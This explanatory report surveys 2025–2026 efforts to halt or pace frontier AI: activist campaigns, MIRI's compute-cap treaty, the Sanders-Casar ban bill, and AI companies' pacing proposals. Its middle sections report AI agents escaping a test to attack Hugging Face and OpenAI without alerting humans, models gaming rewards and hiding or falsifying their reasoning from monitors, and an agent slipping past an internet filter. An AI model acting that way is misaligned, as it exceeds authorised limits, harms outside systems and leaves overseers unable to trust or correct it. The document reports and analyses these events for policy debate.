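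In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who helped found Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Trazzi asked DeepMind only to say that it would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading labs did the same.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, published a plan in 2024 that would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had co-written *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons to set up a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The group asks politicians only to support binding rules on the most powerful AI. More than 100 British parliamentarians had done so by December 2025, though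 they may not want a moratorium.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) has more signatures than any other such demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the early supporters. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories.

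The Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 signatures for the Statement, while the Statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest published count, 134,015, appears on Future of Life Institute pages. The Statement is much shorter than the 2023 letter, so its signatories had less to disagree with, but it also leaves more unsettled, including how close to superintelligence a company may come and who determines when scientists have reached agreement.

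The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since turned to recursive self-improvement, the process that might produce superintelligence. In November 2026 it published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*. By then, Anthropic's chief executive had spent two months calling for the whole industry to slow down.

### How MIRI's treaty would work

Four MIRI researchers set out what a prohibition would require in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council. Other countries would join because they shared the fear of superintelligence, wanted access to AI infrastructure or faced sanctions. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't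 exist, so they include a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

The treaty would start by limiting the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would have outlawed the training of two models anyone can now download, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which used about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale.

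To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would track new chips through the supply chain and look for existing ones using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and roughly two years to reach the threshold for the ban. So a small hidden cluster could do some unapproved training, but it couldn't quickly do the kind the treaty bans.

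Inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first, but Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking, so that fewer inspections would be needed. The United States and China would also each gather their own evidence, because neither would trust the other's.

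The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think this is unavoidable because training methods keep improving. They estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run at the monitoring threshold could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up.

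The ban would cover research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. It would allow specialised uses such as self-driving cars. According to the proposal, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check for it by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Inspectors would also confirm that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

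Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions, and export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. If these failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. This wording is milder than Yudkowsky's, but it could cover sabotage or military force, and the proposal compares such means with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

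The halt would last until developing superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The conditions for lifting it might include several years of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. The proposal leaves the details open. It also acknowledges that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

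### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want US law to ban artificial superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

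The sponsors later described the first definition more narrowly. In their press release of 23 September 2026, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they say superintelligence "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Someone could argue that an existing chatbot already matches people at a broad range of tasks, but it would be harder to argue that one exceeds them across most domains. A court would apply the bill's wording, not either description.

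The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence indefinitely. It would also pause "advanced AI" until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a model review process. Companies would then submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summaries give no deadline for the department, so the pause could last a long time if Congress were slow to fund the department.

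Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. He said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models lie to their users, so a broad reading of the deception criterion could cover products that people already use.

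People who violated the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a company would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

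On 3 September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, although MeriTalk says Sanders introduced it that day. The sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, when it didn't yet have a number. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors said it should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

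The bill has some support inside AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the risks seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

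Sanders has also tried to slow AI by proposing a moratorium on new data centres. His bill, which the Senate referred to committee in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed laws protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The bill avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, but it would also stop data centres unrelated to superintelligence.

### Objections to a halt

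Opponents of a halt often say that if the United States stops, China will win. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

MIRI accepts much of this objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. This is why their treaty covers everyone. The Sanders-Casar bill is more exposed to the objection. It would tell the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but it would start the American pause without waiting for either.

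In 2023, Future of Life Institute staff responded to the worry that other countries would catch up during a pause by saying that six months was too short for that. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's later estimate and doesn't help to defend a halt lasting decades. They also said that nobody wins by launching a system that might be uncontrollable. This second reply is much better, but it works only if superintelligence would escape its builders' control. If the winner could control it, a country that stopped alone would be taking a huge risk. So arguments about China often stem from disagreement about whether anyone can control superintelligence.

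Even if governments agreed to a halt, they might not be able to verify it. Supporters point out that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. Scher and colleagues doubted in 2025 that any large secret state-run AI facilities existed yet, which is part of their case for acting soon. But they concede that it is hard to predict whether inspections would prevent covert projects. They also see early signs that developers can improve models by using more computing power to run them instead of to train them, which limits on training wouldn't cover.

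Defining which models to halt is also a problem. When critics complained in 2023 that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, FLI suggested measuring the amount of computation used in a training run, as MIRI's treaty does. A computation limit is clear, but it can ban a large, harmless model and miss a small, dangerous one.

The Sanders-Casar definitions are based on what a system can do, which is closer to what people fear. But nobody can be sure what a model can do before training it, so a developer might find out that a system was illegal only after building it. Reviewing plans in advance would reduce this problem, but officials would still have to predict the result. A workable law would probably need a computing power limit to determine which projects officials review and capability tests to determine which ones they stop.

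Civil libertarians have reason to dislike MIRI's treaty in particular. Governments would track privately owned chips, interview researchers and decide which ideas people may pursue. A university that wanted 17 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the current path is worse, because if a company succeeds in building superintelligence, between one and ten people could control it. They note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research, and suggest keeping the new powers narrow and under multilateral control.

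Their comparison assumes that someone will build superintelligence fairly soon unless stopped. A reader who doubts this would see them as proposing a large and certain increase in state power to prevent something that may never happen. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because few people had a use for enriched uranium, while businesses and laboratories everywhere use fast chips.

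Another objection is that a halt now would be premature and governments should wait until AI is clearly dangerous. MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Waiting would also let chips spread further.

Some AI companies hope to use AI to solve alignment. If that worked, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think early systems may be too weak to do this, and systems strong enough may be too dangerous to trust. They concede the plan might work if companies became far more cautious, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

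The halt would have major drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's lead, damage to financial markets and possible leaks of secrets through inspections. MIRI accepts these because it thinks even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable, and it notes that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. It is hard to disagree if the 10% is right, but estimates of extinction risk from AI are mostly expert judgement, whereas engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from past failures. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could accept MIRI's reasoning and still reject the treaty.

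### Protest, threats and violence

PauseAI asks its supporters to protest peacefully and within the law. Stop AI accepts arrest for civil disobedience but also has a policy of nonviolence. In November 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of a threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI. The group said that one of its members had made statements renouncing nonviolence and had assaulted another member, who had refused him access to its funds. It said it had expelled him and informed the police.

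Stop AI therefore did what a nonviolent group should do when a member frightens the others. Critics can still reasonably worry that telling people a company may kill everyone on Earth will lead some of them to violence. That is a good reason for campaigners to say explicitly that they want governments to act, not individuals. But an accusation like the one Acutus made after the attack on Sam Altman's home would need evidence that a group had encouraged or helped the attacker, not just that it shared the attacker's fears.

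### How large are these groups?

The groups that want a halt are mostly small, and FLI is the only wealthy one. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave it a donation worth about $665m in 2021, and it says it has more than 35 full-time staff. MIRI has much less money, and in December 2025 it set out to raise $6m in its first fundraiser for six years. PauseAI and Stop AI depend heavily on volunteers. A PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew only dozens of people.

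None of this compares with the roughly 166,000 names on FLI's two petitions, a total that adds the highest count for each, but signing a petition takes a minute and the same person can sign both. The groups also gain reach by joining much larger organisations in making less demanding requests. PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI.

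Some of the newest campaigners have far larger audiences than PauseAI or MIRI. On 3 October 2026, more than 60 online creators, including Mark Rober and the makers of the Kurzgesagt videos, launched the Team Human campaign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they want an international agreement to slow AI down, which falls short of a halt.

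## What do the AI companies and their staff ask for?

None of the leading AI companies has asked for a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI now want binding rules and some coordinated slowing, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, fall in between. The companies' employees also disagree with one another, and some want the companies to stop training new models.

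### The break-ins of summer 2026

Most of these demands came after companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. In mid-July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when a group of them escaped the test and attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. According to Texas Public Radio, the agents also hacked OpenAI and didn't alert any humans. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* wrongly describes the incident as a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, which was the victim.

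At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worried about a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions. He thought that within 6 to 12 months (by March to September 2027), such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His claim will be hard to check even then, because it is about what a swarm could do, and a company that contains its agents will never find out whether they could have done it.

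### The staff letter

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (Reece, 2026).

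The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but didn't say it already was. Much of what they asked for doesn't exist yet, as MIRI's plans for chip tracking and inspections show. Someone who opposes any slowdown today and someone who hopes for a halt could both sign the letter without contradiction.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved online by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. The next day Fortune (2026) put the total above 1,200, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later gave it as 1,324. Company leaders also signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The list can't show what share of AI staff agreed, and the anonymous signatures are harder for outsiders to check.

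OpenAI also responded with a company statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The company said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help develop the tools. Six weeks later, Altman said the industry needed to pace the frontier now.

### Employees who want more

Staff had resigned over safety before. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Someone who wants pacing, a pause or a ban could make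 that accusation, so it alone doesn't show which he supports.

Employees who stayed also spoke up. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on 12 September, "If we are to survive, we must pace the frontier."

On 24 November the news site Axios reported that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered their companies' unreleased models too dangerous to release. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, according to IBTimes UK. They said that keeping the models under control in tests had become difficult and at times impossible. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted future models kept for internal use, and some wanted training to stop.

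The sources named two technical problems. The first is that in reinforcement learning, developers reward models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward without doing the task properly. They may also bypass a safety rule if that raises their score. The second is that many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour, but the most advanced internal models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people checking it. If that is right, developers are losing one of their main ways of noticing the first problem.

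This report is good evidence that some insiders want training stopped, but it can't show how many. Its sources were anonymous, and people "familiar with" a debate may not all be employees. Two engineers, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill under their own names, which is better evidence that the position exists inside the companies.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The point about internal models is a reasonable objection to the employees who want internal use only, but it supports those who want training to stop. Anthropic does use powerful models that it hasn't released. In August it described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for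 coding and generating data and it had no plans to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Amodei's three steps

In January, Amodei was asking for transparency laws. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted governments to be able to intervene when companies deploy systems that pose significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In his September essay, he asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He attributed the change to the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI.

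Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each frontier company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine models during and after training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls this the key step for verification, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can tell whether a company is keeping it.

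The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. The obvious obstacle is competition law, which generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China and to protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These aims conflict, since China has little reason to slow down under an agreement designed to preserve an American lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt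 to curb China's AI development.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when FLI asked for its six-month pause, because the models of the time were too weak to be useful for studying alignment. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how those failures arise. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

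This answers "what would you do with the time?" better than the 2023 letter did. But if stronger models are more useful to study, there will always be a safety argument for building the next one before slowing down. Amodei needs to explain when the models are informative enough, and critics who favour a halt would say they already are.

### How his rivals responded

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Musk wrote only that "Dario is right", without committing SpaceX to anything specific. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would slow releases but not development, so it wouldn't address Amodei's main worry, which is AI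 building more capable AI inside the companies.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Zuckerberg was the main exception among the leading developers. He suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He accepts voluntary caution by individual companies. His chief scientist signed the staff letter, but that doesn't contradict this view.

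Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the suggestion comes from Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In August, FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, had made a related point about OpenAI's decision to delay a model, telling Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

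### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei answered part of Karpf's objection on 30 November by asking for laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he sets out five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally.
- Independent testers would examine new models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
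- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it could help develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The first three proposals belong in the same category as compulsory testing and audits. The last two would make pacing a legal requirement, so Amodei is now asking for much more than the transparency laws he wanted in January, but less than a pause.

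The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Suppose a company needed 90 days to get from one generation of models to the next, with the newest model doing much of the research. A wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen that cycle by 67% to 100%. If AI sped up the work until the cycle took only 30 days, the same wait could make it three to four times as long. The limit therefore matters more as development accelerates, so Amodei's comparison of it to a reactor's control rod makes sense. The real effect would be smaller than these figures, because the company's researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

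Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule for itself, keeping each new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays Reuters' observation that this is far shorter than what Amodei wants the law to require. In the 90-day example, 14 days would add at most 16%. It is understandable that a company would accept a longer delay only if its rivals had to accept it too, but the gap shows how little Anthropic is prepared to slow down alone.

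Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks even the legal version is too weak. Amodei opposes "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement, but Yoon says Amodei's rules would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on as before with official endorsement. If they are right, better testers wouldn't help much, because the science behind the tests doesn't exist yet.

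Others thought Amodei had asked for too much. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan gives officials a kill switch but does nothing to make sure they use it well. He also expected the largest labs to write the rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons. If Amodei said yes, critics could fairly call him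 a reluctant supporter of a halt. His essay suggests that he would say no, in which case the claim that he secretly wants AI stopped would be wrong.

### What OpenAI wants to limit

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, it asked for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and a shared way of reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. In the same document, OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals. It is trying to create a self-improvement loop, in which AI helps develop better AI, though it wants people to remain part of that loop.

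The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has also taken employees through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed more specifically that developers agree not to cross certain limits until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

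Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. An OpenAI model began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76, and the company expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% at 0.68 to 0.7.

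A common measure would make a limit easier to enforce than a vague promise of caution, but perplexity has serious weaknesses as that measure. Pachocki admits that companies use different test data and that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without its perplexity falling. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which came from later stages of training. Pachocki says limits should also use other measurements, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he doesn't specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach or who would verify it.

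On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI also wanted companies to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

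Taken literally, this is a conditional ban on the most powerful forms of superintelligence, which is closer to FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* than anything Amodei has proposed. But FLI would prohibit all superintelligence until its conditions are met, whereas OpenAI would allow some forms of it and still thinks it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limit has no number or enforcer, so nobody can tell whether it would ever stop OpenAI from doing something it wanted to do. Altman called it "a high-level idea", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

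### What the companies have done

In February 2026 Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In November Amodei said that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new policy may seldom require a pause. He also wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. The company had withdrawn a more formal promise nine months earlier, which bears on how much weight to give this one.

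In August the companies seemed to switch roles. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, and paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said it didn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

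The companies did pause, but only briefly. At the start of September, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted to trusted testers. That week Anthropic released updated models that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This change did not necessarily weaken safety, since it may simply reflect fewer false alarms. Still, both companies kept improving their products for customers while warning that the industry was moving too fast.

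OpenAI went further later that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it is the best answer so far to critics who complained in September that no company had named a model it would delay. But OpenAI soon moved ahead with other models. The chart it published with Pachocki's proposal included GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

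Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in November, when it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said it would wait longer if the work wasn't good enough by then. Freedom Bunker says the company has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competitors are, which is fair as a measure of commercial cost. But it is a small fraction of the extra year or two that he says would make a large difference to safety.

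### Have the evaluators got in?

Anthropic has kept at least part of its promise to admit outsiders. It says it is giving six METR staff employee-like access, and a separate team of four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Mother Jones reports that METR published its results on 5 November and found Anthropic's AI development progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI then published its own richer data, which showed only a small acceleration on a similar measure. So the evidence for one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing is mixed, at least outside Anthropic.

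The arrangement is also weaker than the banking comparison suggests. A bank can't send its examiners away, but METR is there only because Anthropic lets it in. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from METR's published report, saying that it could have helped competitors. METR takes no money from the labs, which helps, but during the project Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined. METR has since changed its policy so that a researcher in that position would have to withdraw. thezvi thinks the labs are doing good things but haven't provided the full access they promised. A law could fix part of this by giving evaluators a right of entry and specifying what companies may withhold.

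### Positions on particular bills

OpenAI fought SB 53, California's safety-reporting law, in 2025. According to ZURB, it now wants the law to also require companies to monitor models during training. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly before it passed.

Anthropic's record in Washington is more contested. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's principles but says the company has used its influence to support "exactly one federal bill", an industry draft from October. He says the draft would override certain state AI laws and prevent the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. In his November essay, Amodei asks for nearly the reverse, with federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" and states free to go further in most areas.

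Bullock's "exactly one" needs some qualification, because Amodei's essay also backs three bills as ways to restrain China, though none would do what his five principles call for. Even Anthropic's late endorsement of SB 53 is hard to reconcile with Bullock's claim that everything about the company's lobbying fits an attempt to escape oversight. But Bullock proposes a fair test, which is to turn Amodei's principles into a bill and see whether Anthropic's lobbyists work for it. Representative Greg Casar similarly wrote that blog posts are "nice" but laws are "better."

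Amodei says that obeying AI safety laws shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that new rules shouldn't weaken the existing right to sue. This is evidence against David Sacks's suspicion that the labs are really worried about lawsuits, because a company seeking protection from lawsuits wouldn't ask for this.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of wanting to outlaw downloadable, open-weights models. Days before the staff letter, other companies signed a statement in favour of such models and Anthropic didn't. In a response quoted by Willison, the company said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It did ask for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of someone else's.

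OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future and also put his name to OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence. An executive's political spending is separate from the company's policy, so it would be wrong to treat the super PAC's positions as OpenAI's. But voters and legislators can reasonably ask Brockman how he reconciles his support for both.

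### Is there an agreement to slow down?

The companies have come closest to a joint commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company on 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, so the auditing is voluntary. None of the commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

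By early December 2026, no group of developers had publicly agreed to a shared limit on capabilities or waiting period. OpenAI had proposed perplexity limits, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer accepting them. The US and Chinese governments had set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help in a crisis but doesn't slow AI development.

Google's recent releases show why Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that apply to everyone. Hassabis supported pacing in September, but there was no agreement to do it, and according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

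## What do AI researchers in general want?

Many AI researchers share the campaigners' fear of extinction, but they disagree about whether AI should slow down. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

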